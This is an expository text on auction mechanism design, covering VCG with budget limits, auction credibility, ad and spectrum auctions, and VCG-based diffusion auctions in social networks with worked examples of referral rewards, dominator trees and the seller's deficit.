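A bidder may have no dominant strategy even if she could afford every price she might face. In an example adapted from Ausubel and Milgrom, two metronomes are for sale. Ada has 12 dollars and values one metronome at 10 and two at 20. Ben values one at 8. Cleo will bid either 0 or 11 for one, and Ada doesn't know which. If Ada could bid her true values, she would pay 8 in both cases, winning two metronomes if Cleo bids 0 and one if Cleo bids 11.

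Now suppose no bid may exceed the bidder's budget, so Ada can offer at most 12 for two metronomes. If Cleo bids 0, Ada must bid less than 4 for a single metronome, because otherwise the teacher will give her one and Ben the other. If Cleo bids 11, then to win anything Ada must bid more than 8 for a single one, so no bid for a single metronome is right in both cases.

VCG may be a poor fit when a bidder's values exceed the cash she can raise. *Ascending Auctions with Package Bidding* (Ausubel and Milgrom, 2001) describes an alternative in which bidders raise their offers for packages round by round. If they bid straightforwardly, the outcome is the core outcome with the lowest revenue. This format works better when budgets are limited because bidders can respond to prices as they go, but straightforward bidding is an equilibrium only when items are substitutes.

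### Disclosure and trust

Under VCG, bidders reveal the most they would pay, and they may worry about who will use that figure later. A supplier who reports her true cost this year gives the buyer an advantage in next year's negotiations. Disclosure can also embarrass the seller. When New Zealand sold spectrum rights by second-price auction, the highest bid was sometimes orders of magnitude above the price, and according to Day and Milgrom, people lost their jobs over it.

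Sellers can use encryption to prove, without publishing the bids, that they applied the rule. They can also collect less information. *Iterative Vickrey Auctions via Linear Programming* (2025) describes an auction that quotes prices in rounds and stops when it can calculate the VCG payments. It does this without learning bidders' full values. In a simplified spectrum sale with five bidders, the two winners paid the VCG amounts, 225 and 160.

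Bidders must also be able to trust the seller, because each bidder sees only her own bid and price. In the speaker sale that earned nothing, the teacher could tell Ben that Cleo had bid only 1 and tell Cleo the same about Ben. She would collect 9 dollars from each, and neither could detect the lie. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction *credible* if the auctioneer has no reason to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. Second-price auctions are not credible in this sense. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) repeats their story of a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted taking advantage of high mail bids from an elderly customer who trusted him. If bidders expect the seller to charge the winner her full bid, they will shade their bids as in a first-price auction.

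Akbarpour and Li studied auctions that sell one item to similar bidders with independent values, earn the seller the most, and charge only the winner. Among these, the first-price auction is the only credible one with sealed bids, and the ascending auction is the only credible one that is truthful. A seller can therefore have any two of sealed bids, truthfulness and credibility, but not all three.

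Later work favours the ascending auction. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) finds that a seller with private information can profit by changing the timing or the reserve during a first-price or Dutch auction, while the ascending auction remains credible. However, *Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) shows that, among the auctions that earn the seller the most, credibility guarantees only the weaker of two standards of protection against fake bids planted by the seller. A seller who must use sealed bids can have a trusted outsider open them, as Vickrey suggested.

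### Online advertising

The largest sellers to adopt VCG are advertising platforms. A search engine sells several slots on a page, and the higher ones get more clicks. Suppose the top slot gets 100 clicks, the second gets 60, and a click is worth $10, $8 and $5 to three advertisers. In the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, each winner pays the next-highest bid for every click. If everyone bids honestly, the top advertiser pays $8 per click and gains $2 × 100 = $200. If she bid $7 instead, she would drop to the second slot, pay $5 per click and gain $5 × 60 = $300, so honest bidding is not always the best strategy in GSP.

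Under VCG she pays the value of the clicks the others lose. Without her, they would get 8 × 100 + 5 × 60 = 1,100 dollars of value, and with her they get 8 × 60 = 480. She pays 620 and gains 380, so the top slot is now better for her. The platform can collect this amount without forecasting clicks if it charges her 8 dollars for each click on the top slot and credits her 8 − 5 = 3 dollars for each click on the second, which gives 800 − 180 = 620.

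*The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2014) describes how Google came to use both GSP and VCG. Google introduced GSP in February 2002. A few months later Eric Veach, the engineer who had designed GSP, worked out a truthful version, which the economist Hal Varian recognised as VCG. Google considered switching that summer but shelved the idea because its engineers were busy with the fast-growing GSP auction, VCG was harder to explain to advertisers, and advertisers would have had to raise their bids.

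Switching from GSP to VCG can lower revenue if advertisers don't adjust their bids. The lowest revenue GSP can earn in equilibrium equals VCG's revenue. In the example, that is 920 dollars, with the middle advertiser bidding 6.20 under GSP and 8 under VCG. If he had kept bidding 6.20 after a switch, the top advertiser would have paid 548 dollars instead of 620.

In 2012 Google reconsidered VCG for contextual ads, which it matches to the text of a web page. By then it could choose how to display the ads, and one highly relevant ad, enlarged and shown alone, sometimes attracts more clicks than four ordinary ones. That choice was difficult to price under GSP, but VCG could price it like any other outcome. Contextual ads also competed in exchanges that ran second-price auctions, where honest bids are best, and bids made for GSP didn't suit them. Google launched a system close to VCG in late 2012.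 Varian and Harris report that special cases made it hard to build but that it seemed to work well, and that Facebook was also using VCG.

Advertising passes most of the checks. An advertiser typically wants one slot on a page, so the slots are substitutes, and Varian and Harris judged that most of the published objections to VCG didn't matter for their auction. *Sponsored Questions and How to Auction Them* (2025) builds on the same approach and would let advertisers bid on which question to put to a user and then on the ad that follows. In its example, one question is worth $21 to the first advertiser and $9 to the second, and another is worth $20 to the first and $12 to the second. The second question wins because its total value is $32, compared with $30 for the first. The first advertiser pays nothing, and the second pays $21 − $20 = $1 because the first question would have won without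 his bid.

### Spectrum sales

Spectrum sales fail the revenue check because licences for neighbouring areas or adjacent frequencies can be worth far more together than apart. *Beyond Revenue and Welfare* (2025) explains that regulators have instead turned to multi-round auctions. In the simultaneous multiple round auction, bidders adjust their demands as the prices of all the licences rise.

The combinatorial clock auction comes closer to VCG. As the lecture *Spectrum Auctions* (2025) describes, the auctioneer first raises the prices of licences that too many bidders want. Once demand no longer exceeds supply, bidders submit sealed bids for packages of licences, within limits set by their earlier choices, and winners pay prices set by a second-price type of rule. Regulators have often used core-selecting prices at this stage. PolicyTracker's *Incentive auctions absence is as notable as presence*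 reported that the format had become less popular by 2020.

The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used VCG itself in one part of its 2016–17 auction, which moved spectrum from television broadcasters to mobile carriers. After the main stage had settled how many blocks of frequencies each carrier would get, a second stage decided which blocks, at VCG prices. The FCC wanted this stage to draw as little money as possible away from the main one. Maniyar reports what happened in the area around DeKalb, Illinois, and Kenosha, Wisconsin:

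| | T-Mobile | U.S. Cellular | Dish Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks won | B, C, D | E, F, G | A |
| Amount bid for those blocks (millions of dollars) | 3.5 | 8.7 | 0 |
| Price paid (dollars) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dish bid about 237,000 dollars for block G, but U.S. Cellular got that block without paying for it, probably because each carrier's blocks had to be adjacent. With T-Mobile on B, C and D, moving Dish to G would have left U.S. Cellular with A, E and F. Dish could have had G only if both other carriers had moved, so neither displaced it alone. Dish was in Ada's position, and the outcome was outside the core.

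But a core-selecting rule would have raised only about 237,000 dollars there, since no other bidder was competing for the blocks. The low revenue came mostly from thin competition. Maniyar proposes dividing the gains as equally as the core allows. In his example with three licences and two buyers who value one licence at 10 and 8, the seller and both buyers would end with 6 each, whereas VCG would leave the seller with nothing. No truthful and efficient auction can always produce such a division, so he has the seller and buyers bargain over it and assumes they already know one another's values.

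## Selling through a social network: bids, invitations and rewards

The DeKalb licences sold for nothing because hardly anyone else wanted them. A seller with too few bidders can set a reserve price, but finding another bidder often helps more. In the earlier examples, three bidders with no reserve brought in 50 dollars on average, compared with 42 dollars from two bidders and a reserve of 50 dollars. *Mechanism Design Powered by Social Interactions* (2021) cites Bulow and Klemperer's general result that, when bidders are alike, a plain second-price auction with one extra bidder earns at least as much as the best possible auction without that bidder.

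Sellers usually find more buyers by advertising, which costs money whether or not anyone suitable responds. A seller could instead ask her existing buyers to tell their friends, but they have a reason not to, because each friend who joins competes with them.

### The model and a five-buyer sale

In the model of Li and colleagues, a seller with one item can at first reach only her neighbours, the people she knows directly. Each buyer's value and neighbours are private information, so a buyer reports both a bid and the neighbours she tells about the sale. Those neighbours can then bid and tell others in the same way.

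Buyer $i$ has a value $v_i$ and a set of neighbours $N_i$. She reports a bid $b_i$ and a set $N_i'$ that contains some, all or none of her neighbours. She cannot invite strangers or made-up people. The model also assumes that passing on the news costs nothing and that the item is worth nothing to the seller.

Suppose the music teacher is selling a music stand. She knows only Ada and Dora. Ada knows Ben and Emil, and Ben knows Cleo. The number after each name is what the stand is worth to that person, in dollars.

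```
Teacher --- Ada (2) --- Ben (8) --- Cleo (10)
   |           |
   |           +------- Emil (5)
   |
   +------- Dora (3)
```

The stand should go to Cleo, whom the teacher has never met. Cleo will hear about it only if Ada tells Ben and Ben tells her.

### Why Ben keeps quiet

Suppose the teacher runs an ordinary second-price auction among whoever turns up. If everybody passes on the news, Cleo wins and pays 8 dollars, and Ben gets nothing. If Ben doesn't tell Cleo, the two highest bids are his 8 and Emil's 5, so he gets the stand for 5 dollars and gains 3. He will therefore keep Cleo out. The stand then goes to Ben, who values it 2 dollars less than Cleo does, and the teacher collects 5 dollars instead of 8.

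Ben's reasoning applies to every buyer in a second-price auction. The winner gains her value minus the highest rival bid, and an extra rival can raise that bid but not lower it. Telling nobody about the sale is therefore a best strategy whatever the others do. *Mechanisms with Referrals* (Lee, 2017) shows this for a sale with three buyers. Ada has no reason to talk either, since Dora outbids her anyway. If Ada tells neither Ben nor Emil, Dora gets the stand for 2 dollars and total welfare is 3 instead of 10.

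Not inviting a neighbour does more damage than bidding falsely. If Ada bids 1 instead of 2, the same five people still take part, but if she doesn't tell Ben about the sale, the teacher loses both Ben and Cleo as bidders.

### Dependents, critical inviters and rewards

A buyer's *dependents* are the people who can hear of the sale only through her. Ben has one dependent, Cleo. Ada has three (Ben, Emil and Cleo) because every chain of invitations to them passes through her. Dora, Emil and Cleo have none.

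A *critical inviter* is a buyer through whom every chain of invitations to the highest bidder passes. Cleo is the highest bidder, so the critical inviters are Ada and Ben. Emil is Ada's dependent but not a critical inviter, because Cleo would hear of the sale without him.

Xiao, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizations of Network Auctions and Generalizations of VCG*, measure what each buyer adds to the sale by her *reward*, the highest bid overall minus the highest bid left when she and her dependents are removed. If $H$ is the highest bid overall and $H_{-i}$ the highest bid without buyer $i$ and her dependents, then

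$$R_i = H - H_{-i}.$$

In the VCG mechanism for a network sale, the seller gives the item to the highest bidder, charges her what she bid, and pays each buyer, including the winner, her reward.

| | Ada | Ben | Cleo | Dora | Emil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bid | 2 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| Dependents | Ben, Cleo, Emil | Cleo | none | none | none |
| Highest bid without the buyer and any dependents | 3 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
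| Reward | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Net payment to the teacher | −7 | −5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Cleo pays 10 dollars for the stand and gets 2 back, so her net payment is 8. Ada receives 7 dollars and Ben receives 5, though neither gets the stand. The teacher takes in 10 dollars and pays out 14, which leaves her 4 dollars worse off than if she had given the stand away. The buyers gain 14 dollars between them, so total welfare is 14 − 4 = 10, which is the value of the stand to Cleo.

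The loss has the same cause as the 13-dollar bill for the route through Dora's and Emil's links. Cleo joins the sale only if Ada and Ben both take part, so the teacher pays each of them in full for bringing her in. A seller who insists on efficiency, truthfulness and individual rationality cannot always avoid such a loss.

If nobody has any dependents, the rule reduces to the second-price auction. The winner's reward is then the gap between the two highest bids, so she pays the second-highest bid, and everyone else's reward is zero.

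Xiao and colleagues prove that when VCG is used in a network and there is a single highest bidder, only that bidder and her critical inviters receive anything. In *Emerging Methods of Auction Design in Social Networks*, Guo and Hao give an example with thirteen buyers. The winner values the item at 12 and pays 11, her three critical inviters receive 8, 3 and 2, and the other nine buyers receive nothing. The seller loses 2, but would have earned 2 by selling to one of the three buyers she knew.

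A buyer's reward depends on what the others could have done without her, not on her effort or how many people she told. If Emil also valued the stand at 10, Ben's reward would fall from 5 to 0, because the teacher could get a bid of 10 without Ben or Cleo. Ada's reward would stay at 7, because the teacher can't reach Emil without her either.

Other organisers have used simpler formulas to pay people along a chain of invitations. In a 2009 contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, teams competed to find ten red weather balloons hidden across the United States. The winning team, from MIT, attracted more than 5,000 participants by paying whoever found a balloon, whoever had invited that person, and so on up the chain. That formula pays people for their place in the chain, whereas a VCG reward can be zero for someone who told the eventual winner about the sale, if the winner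 could also have heard of it from somebody else.

### The Clarke rule with a different "without"

The network rule is the Clarke pivot rule from the earlier sections, with "without the agent" taken to mean without her and her dependents. The pivot term for buyer $i$ is then $H_{-i}$, the most that the item could be worth to the people who would still have heard of the sale. The value that the others get from the actual outcome is $H$ if someone else wins, and 0 if she wins herself. So a buyer who loses pays

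$$p_i = H_{-i} - H = -R_i,$$

and a buyer who wins, with $b_i = H$, pays

$$p_i = H_{-i} - 0 = b_i - R_i.$$

Without Ben, Emil would get the stand and the others' welfare would be 5. With Ben present, Cleo gets it instead, which raises their welfare to 10. Ben's externality is therefore +5, and VCG pays him that amount, as the table shows.

When the teacher calculates Ben's pivot term, she has to leave out everybody whose presence depends on him, because a Groves payment is truthful only if the agent cannot affect $h_i$. If she removed only Ben and kept Cleo, the term would be 10 and his payment would be 10 − 10 = 0. Ben could then do better by saying nothing to Cleo, since the term would fall to 5 and he would win the stand and gain 3 dollars. The teacher would make the same mistake if she removed Dora's costs from the route problem but still used Dora's link.

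Lee arrived at this rule independently, for any joint decision and not just the sale of one item, and splits the payment in two. One part is the usual VCG payment, which takes the list of participants as given. The other is a credit for the people the agent brought in, equal to the best welfare of all the other participants minus the best welfare of those who would have come anyway. Suppose the stand were worth 12 dollars to Ben. He would win, and his usual payment would be Cleo's bid of 10. His credit would be 10 − 5 = 5, so he would pay 5 dollars, the same as if he had never told Cleo about the sale.

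### Why honest bids and full invitations are best

If we hold fixed what every other buyer would bid and whom each would invite on hearing of the sale, buyer $i$ cannot change $H_{-i}$. Any chain of invitations that avoids her contains only other people's invitations, so anyone who can hear of the sale without her will hear of it whatever she does.

Now let $K(N_i')$ be the highest bid among all the other participants when she tells the neighbours in $N_i'$. If she wins, she pays $H_{-i}$ and her utility is $v_i - H_{-i}$. If she loses, the highest bid overall is $K(N_i')$, so she receives $K(N_i') - H_{-i}$. She would therefore like to win when $v_i$ is above $K(N_i')$ and lose when it is below. Bidding $v_i$ does both, so no bid can give her more than

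$$\max\{v_i,\,K(N_i')\} - H_{-i}.$$

Telling more neighbours can only add participants. Nobody drops out because somebody else has joined, and the newcomers may bring in others, so $K(N_i') \le K(N_i)$. Writing $u_i(b_i, N_i')$ for her utility from a report, and joining the two steps,

$$u_i(b_i, N_i') \;\le\; \max\{v_i, K(N_i')\} - H_{-i} \;\le\; \max\{v_i, K(N_i)\} - H_{-i} \;=\; u_i(v_i, N_i).$$

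The right-hand side is what she gets by bidding her true value and telling all her neighbours about the sale. She cannot do better by bidding falsely, hiding neighbours, or both.

If Ben doesn't tell Cleo about the sale and bids honestly, he buys the stand for 5 dollars and gains 3, as in the second-price auction. If he tells her, he receives 5 dollars. Ada could win by bidding 11, but she would pay Dora's bid of 3 dollars for a stand worth 2 to her, and lose a dollar instead of receiving 7. If Ada told only Emil and not Ben, Emil would win and her reward would be 5 − 3 = 2 dollars.

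The order of the two steps matters because the step about invitations holds only for an honest bid, although Li and colleagues state it for any fixed bid. Suppose again that the stand is worth 12 to Ben, and that he bids 6. If he tells Cleo, she wins and he receives 5 dollars. If he hides her, he wins, pays 5 and gains 7. So a buyer who understates his value can have a reason to hide a neighbour. The theorem still holds, because Ben also gains 7 by bidding 12 and telling Cleo, and no report gains him more.

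The same formula implies individual rationality. The buyers who would hear of the sale without buyer $i$ take part no matter whom she invites, so $K(N_i')$ is never below $H_{-i}$. An honest bidder's utility is therefore never negative, even if she invites nobody. For example, Ben cannot lose money by bidding 8 and telling no one about the sale.

A theorem from 2020 gives a way to check any single-item network sale without repeating the proof. As Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproofness and Monotone Allocation of Auction in Social Networks*, restate it, such a sale is truthful and individually rational exactly when it meets these conditions:

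- Raising a bid never turns a winner into a loser.
- What a buyer pays if she wins, and what she pays if she loses, do not depend on her bid.
- Telling more neighbours never increases either payment.
- The difference between the two payments equals the lowest bid with which she would win.
- A buyer who tells nobody and loses never has to pay.

Applied to Ben, with the other bids as they are, the conditions separate the two rules:

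| | Lowest winning bid | Ben pays if he wins | Ben receives if he loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price auction, Ben hides Cleo | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Second-price auction, Ben tells Cleo | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Network VCG, Ben hides Cleo | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Network VCG, Ben tells Cleo | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Under both rules, Ben needs a higher bid to win once Cleo joins. In the second-price auction his price also rises, which breaks the third condition. Under network VCG his price stays at 5, and if he loses, the teacher pays him 5, which is the difference between the bid he has to beat and his price.

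Full honesty is always a best strategy, but sometimes other strategies are equally good. Ada would still receive 7 dollars if she told Ben but not Emil, because without her the teacher would still have only Dora's bid of 3. She therefore has no financial reason to tell Emil or to leave him out, but the teacher is worse off without him. With Emil missing, the highest bid without Ben and Cleo drops from 5 to 3, so Ben's reward rises from 5 to 7 and the teacher loses 6 dollars instead of 4.

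### When a newcomer makes things worse

The proof requires that a newcomer never lower total welfare. This holds when selling one item, because the seller can ignore a low bid. For other joint decisions, Lee has to assume it through a condition he calls "free exclusion", under which any outcome possible with a small group is still possible when more people join.

His example of what happens otherwise is a small swimming pool that everyone who joins will use. Each user values it at 6 minus the number of users. The people are connected in a line, so the organiser can tell only the first person about the pool, who can tell only the second, and so on. The total value is 5 with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 8 with four.

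Under VCG, each person gains the total welfare minus what it would be without him and everyone who depends on him. The first person gains the whole 9, the second gains 9 − 5 = 4, and the third gains 9 − 8 = 1. If the third person told a fourth, total welfare would drop to 8 and the third's gain would fall to 0, so he doesn't invite the fourth. The fourth wouldn't want to join anyway, since he would have to pay more than the crowded pool is worth to him.

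The third person's silence is useful here, because three is the best number of users. An open advertisement would have brought in more, since people would keep joining as long as the pool was worth anything to them. But full truthfulness fails, because the third person does better by hiding a neighbour. If the organiser could turn people away, she would leave the fourth person out, total welfare would stay at 9, and the third person would lose nothing by telling him about the pool.

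### When the news can travel by several routes

In the music-stand network, each buyer can be reached by only one route. Suppose that Dora also knows Ben and tells him about the sale. Ben and Cleo can now hear of it without Ada, so they are no longer her dependents. Removing Ada would now cut off only Emil, and the highest bid would still be Cleo's 10 dollars, so Ada's reward falls from 7 dollars to 0. Ben still receives 5 dollars and Cleo still gets 2 back. The teacher therefore takes in 10 dollars and pays out 7, gaining 3 dollars instead of losing 4.

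Neither Ada nor Dora earns anything for telling Ben, although he had to hear from at least one of them. Each has an externality of zero because the other would have told him, so it doesn't matter who told him first. The teacher must therefore record every invitation, including those to people who had already heard. If she recorded only the first message to reach Ben, and it came from Ada, she would pay Ada 7 dollars even though Dora would have told him anyway.

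*The Referrer's Dilemma* (Jeong, 2020) describes a general conflict behind this. Under VCG, a buyer's payoff never falls when she has more people to refer. Yet if every buyer's connections expand, the buyers do no better and may do worse, while the seller does at least as well as before. Dora's link to Ben fits this pattern. It costs Ada 7 dollars, brings Dora nothing and saves the teacher 7. But that link only duplicates an existing route, and links that bring in new high bidders can have the opposite effect. If nobody passed on the news of the music stand, Dora would buy it for 2 dollars and the buyers would gain 1 dollar in total. When everybody passes the news on, the buyers gain 14 and the teacher loses 4.

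In large social networks, most people can be reached in several ways. Zhang and colleagues point out that a buyer is therefore very unlikely to be a critical inviter, so VCG and the rules that reward the same positions give most people little incentive to invite others. Telling friends is still a best strategy, but someone in Dora's position does equally well by doing nothing, so she may not bother if sending the message takes even a little effort. Some later rules also reward buyers who are not critical.

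### Computing the rewards

The seller can compute the rewards directly from their definition. She removes one buyer, searches outward from herself along the remaining invitations to find who would still hear of the sale, and records the highest bid among them. She then puts the buyer back and repeats this for the next one. With $n$ buyers and $m$ invitations, each search takes about $n + m$ steps, so all $n$ searches take about $n(n+m)$, or about eleven trillion steps for a million buyers and ten million invitations.

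The seller can do better by working out everyone's dependents at once. In graph theory, a point $x$ *dominates* a point $y$ if every route from the starting point to $y$ passes through $x$. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2022) note in *Sybil-Proof Diffusion Auction in Social Networks* that a buyer's dependents are the buyers she dominates, so the seller can use existing algorithms for dominators. Each buyer's *immediate dominator* is the closest of the people through whom the news must pass to reach her. Joining every buyer to her immediate dominator produces the *dominator tree*, which has the seller at its root. The branch that starts at a buyer consists of that buyer and all her dependents.

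The seller can then find all the rewards in five steps.

1. Draw an arrow from the seller to each of her neighbours, and from each buyer to everyone she told. Search from the seller and discard anyone the news didn't reach.
2. Compute the dominator tree.
3. Work up from the bottom of the tree and note the highest bid in each branch.
4. Walk down the tree from the seller to the highest bidder. Before entering each branch, find the highest bid outside it. This is the largest of the figure from the previous step, the bid of the buyer just passed, and the best bids in that buyer's other branches.
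5. Subtract each of these figures from the highest bid overall. The results are the rewards of the buyers on the walk, and everyone else's reward is zero.

In the original five-buyer sale there is only one route to each person, so the dominator tree has the same shape as the network. The walk goes from the teacher through Ada and Ben to Cleo:

| Branch entered | Bids newly left outside | Highest bid outside | Reward |
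|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | Dora 3 | 3 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Ben's | Ada 2, Emil 5 | 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| Cleo's | Ben 8 | 8 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The teacher looks at each bid only a few times, so everything except building the dominator tree takes time proportional to the size of the network.

The tree is easy to build by hand if no chain of invitations loops back on itself. The seller places each buyer after placing everyone who told her. A buyer with one inviter goes directly below that inviter. A buyer with several goes directly below the closest person that all her inviters' branches have in common. If Dora also tells Ben, his inviters are Ada and Dora, whose branches share only the teacher, so Ben goes directly below the teacher even though the teacher doesn't know him. The walk to Cleo now starts with Ben, so Ada isn't on it and her reward is zero.

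Real invitations loop back because friends tell each other, so they need a more general algorithm. Lengauer and Tarjan published the standard one in 1979 (Fraczak, Georgiadis and colleagues, 2013, *Finding Dominators via Disjoint Set Union*). It is best known from compilers, which use dominators to speed up code. Its simple version takes time proportional to $m \log n$, or about 200 million steps for the million-buyer network. A more elaborate version takes almost linear time, but in practice the simple one is at least as fast.

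Truly linear-time methods came later. *Linear-Time Pointer-Machine Algorithms for Path-Evaluation Problems on Trees and Graphs* reports that researchers found and repaired faults in two of the published linear-time arguments. Fraczak and colleagues offer a simpler algorithm that needs only lists, maps and a standard structure for merging sets. The algorithm can also produce evidence that makes its answer easy to check, which would help a seller whose buyers doubt their rewards.

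A seller settling a single sale may not need the dominator tree. Every critical inviter lies on every chain to the highest bidder, including the shortest, so she can find the shortest chain with one search and run the removal test only for the people on it. If the highest bidder is six invitations away, this takes seven searches, or about 77 million steps for the million-buyer network, which is fewer than the simple Lengauer-Tarjan method takes. The dominator tree is better when chains are long. If a million buyers form a line with the highest bidder at the far end, everybody is critical, and the shortcut needs a search for each of them.

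## The seller's deficit and why it cannot be removed for free

The music teacher lost 4 dollars on the stand because she paid both Ada and Ben in full for bringing in the same bidder. The size of such a loss depends on which buyers connect the seller to the winner.

### The seller's balance

Number the critical inviters 1 to $k$ in the order in which the news must pass through them, and let the winner be number $k+1$. Nobody else has a reward. The seller collects the winning bid $H$ and pays out the rewards, so her balance is

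$$B = H - \sum_{j=1}^{k+1} R_j.$$

Since $R_1 = H - H_{-1}$, the first reward cancels most of the winning bid:

$$B = H_{-1} - \sum_{j=2}^{k+1} R_j.$$

The seller's balance is the highest bid available without the first critical inviter, minus the rewards of all later critical buyers, including the winner. In the sale of the stand, the first critical inviter is Ada. The highest bid without her is Dora's 3, Ben's reward is 5 and Cleo's is 2, so the balance is 3 − 5 − 2 = −4. If Dora also tells Ben, he becomes the first critical inviter. The highest bid without him is Emil's 5, so the teacher gains 5 − 2 = 3.

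Replacing each reward by $H - H_{-j}$ gives the same balance in another form:

$$B = \sum_{j=1}^{k+1} H_{-j} - kH.$$

With the other bids fixed, every extra dollar the winner bids costs the seller $k$ dollars. Cleo pays 8 dollars whether she bids 10 or 15, but Ada's and Ben's rewards both rise with her bid. If she bids 15, the teacher loses 14 dollars, compared with 4 if she bids 10.

The loss can be many times the value of the item. Li and colleagues put $l$ buyers in a line, with the seller at one end. The buyer at the far end values the item at 1 and everyone else values it at 0. The far buyer wins and pays 0, the highest bid without her, while each of the other $l-1$ buyers receives a reward of 1, so the seller's balance is $-(l-1)$. With a hundred buyers, the seller pays out 99 dollars to sell an item worth one dollar. If she had dealt only with the buyer next to her, her balance would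 have been 0.

### When there is no deficit

Lee gives an exact condition for a deficit under VCG, which covers any joint decision. Each honest agent gains her marginal contribution, which in a network includes what her dependents add. The agents' gains and the organiser's balance add up to social welfare, so the organiser loses money exactly when the marginal contributions add up to more than social welfare. For the stand, the contributions add up to 14 and welfare is 10, so the organiser loses 4. In Lee's swimming pool example, the three users' gains also add up to 14, but the pool is worth 9 to them, so the organiser loses 5.

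Lee also shows how the seller's revenue depends on the newcomer's value. Suppose a seller knows two buyers, who value an item at 1 and 2, and the first can bring in a third. If the third buyer's value $z$ is above 2, he wins and pays 2, and the first buyer receives a reward of $z - 2$. The seller is left with $4 - z$, so she earns 1 if $z$ is 3 and loses 1 if $z$ is 5. Without the third buyer she would have earned 1, so he raises her revenue only if his value is between 1 and 3.

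A strong bid from outside the chain protects the seller. Whoever would still hear of the sale without the first critical inviter would also hear of it without any later one, so no $H_{-j}$ is below $H_{-1}$. The second form of the balance then gives $B \ge (k+1)H_{-1} - kH$, and there is no deficit if

$$H_{-1} \ge \frac{k}{k+1}\,H.$$

With one critical inviter, the seller avoids a deficit if the best bid outside her branch is at least half the winning bid. Two thirds is enough with two critical inviters, and 90 percent is enough with nine. The seller can sometimes break even when the outside bid is lower. For example, the teacher would break even if Dora bid 6, because Ben's bid of 8 keeps Cleo's reward small.

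The teacher can calculate her balance once the bids are in, but she can't call off the sale when it is negative. If she did, Ben would do better to hide Cleo. He would then buy the stand for 5 dollars, Ada would receive 5 dollars, and the teacher would break even and let the sale go ahead.

### Why every efficient and truthful rule loses money

A different payment formula would not reduce the deficit. Xiao and colleagues proved that any efficient, truthful and individually rational rule for selling one item must treat the winner and the losers at least as generously as VCG does.

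The first limit is on what the winner pays. Suppose a rule charged Cleo 9 dollars when the highest bid without her is 8. If the stand were worth only 8.50 to her, she would still win, because the rule is efficient, and she would pay at most 8.50, because it is individually rational. Cleo could therefore bid 8.50 instead of her true value and save at least 50 cents, so the rule would not be truthful. The same argument rules out any price above 8. A winner with dependents could hide them and then lower her bid, so she can't pay more than the highest bid from anyone other than her and her dependents.

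Ben's case takes one more step. Imagine that the stand were worth 9.99 to him.

1. If he hid Cleo, he would be the highest bidder and would pay at most 5, so he would gain at least 4.99.
2. A truthful rule must let him gain at least as much by telling Cleo.
3. If he tells Cleo, she wins, so he can receive the 4.99 only as money.
4. The rule therefore pays at least 4.99 to a Ben who bids 9.99 and tells Cleo. The real Ben, who values the stand at 8, could submit that report, lose, and collect the money.

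Ben must therefore receive at least 4.99 if he bids honestly. The argument works for any bid below Cleo's 10, so he must receive at least 5, which is his reward. By the same argument, every losing buyer must gain at least her reward.

Two buyers are enough to force a loss. Suppose the teacher knows only Ada, who has no use for the item, and Ada knows Cleo, who values it at $1. Cleo can't pay more than $0 and Ada must receive at least $1, so the teacher loses at least $1. If Ada valued the item at between $0 and $1, the loss would be the difference between the two buyers' values.

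Within these limits, VCG charges the winner as much as possible and pays each loser as little as possible. For one item, it therefore earns the seller at least as much as any other efficient, truthful and individually rational rule on every set of bids, not just on average. A teacher who insists on all three properties therefore loses at least 4 dollars on the stand.

Li, Hao and Zhao (2020), in *Incentive-Compatible Diffusion Auctions*, reached the same conclusion from a result that also covers inefficient rules. For any rule under which a winner still wins if she raises her bid or tells fewer people, they found the payments that earn the seller the most. The winner pays the lowest bid that would have won if she had told nobody. Each loser receives the amount by which her invitations raised the bid she needed to win. Ben needed to bid 5 to win before he told Cleo and 10 afterwards, so he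 receives 5. If the highest bidder always wins, these are the VCG payments, so a seller who wants to pay smaller rewards has to change who gets the item.

Entry fees don't solve the deficit either, because a rule that charges them is not individually rational. Even if the seller accepted that, Ada's fee couldn't depend on Cleo's bid, because Ada decides whether Cleo bids. A fixed fee would cover the deficit only up to some value of Cleo's bid.

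The difficulty resembles the one in trade between a buyer and a seller. In the two-buyer line, Ada can have the item for nothing by keeping quiet, so she will let it go to Cleo only if she gets at least what it is worth to her, just as an owner would. Li, Hao and Zhao (2024), in *Extended Abstract of Diffusion Auction Design with Transaction Costs*, describe the impossibility as an extension of the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem. That theorem holds even when honesty only has to be best on average, so weakening truthfulness in that way would not remove the seller's deficit here.

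### Guaranteeing even one percent of the best welfare

Even if a seller accepts some inefficiency, a truthful, individually rational, no-deficit rule that picks the winner without drawing lots cannot guarantee any fixed share of the best possible welfare. Xiao and colleagues proved that for any positive fraction, however small, there are cases where the winner's value is a smaller fraction of the highest value.

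Suppose a rule guaranteed one percent. Ada is again the teacher's only contact and values the item at 0, and Cleo values it at 100. The item must go to Cleo, and since she would win with any positive bid, a truthful rule can't charge her anything.

Suppose the item were worth 0.99 to Ada. If she told Cleo, Cleo would still have to win, because 0.99 is less than one percent of 100. If she hid Cleo, she would be the only buyer and would get the item free, gaining 0.99. A truthful rule must therefore pay her at least 0.99 for bidding 0.99 and telling Cleo. The real Ada can make the same bid, so the teacher must pay her at least 0.99 and collects nothing from Cleo.

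The theorem concerns the worst case, in which someone who hardly wants the item is the only link to someone who wants it very much. Affordable rules may still do well in a typical sale, but a seller who can't exclude the worst case has to choose between a possible loss and the risk of wasting almost all of the value.

### The deficit and the reason to invite shrink together

If the winner has no critical inviter, the seller keeps the highest bid among the buyers who remain when the winner and her dependents are removed. This is at least what the seller would earn from a second-price auction among her own neighbours. How much this helps in practice depends on how often winners in real networks have no critical inviter.

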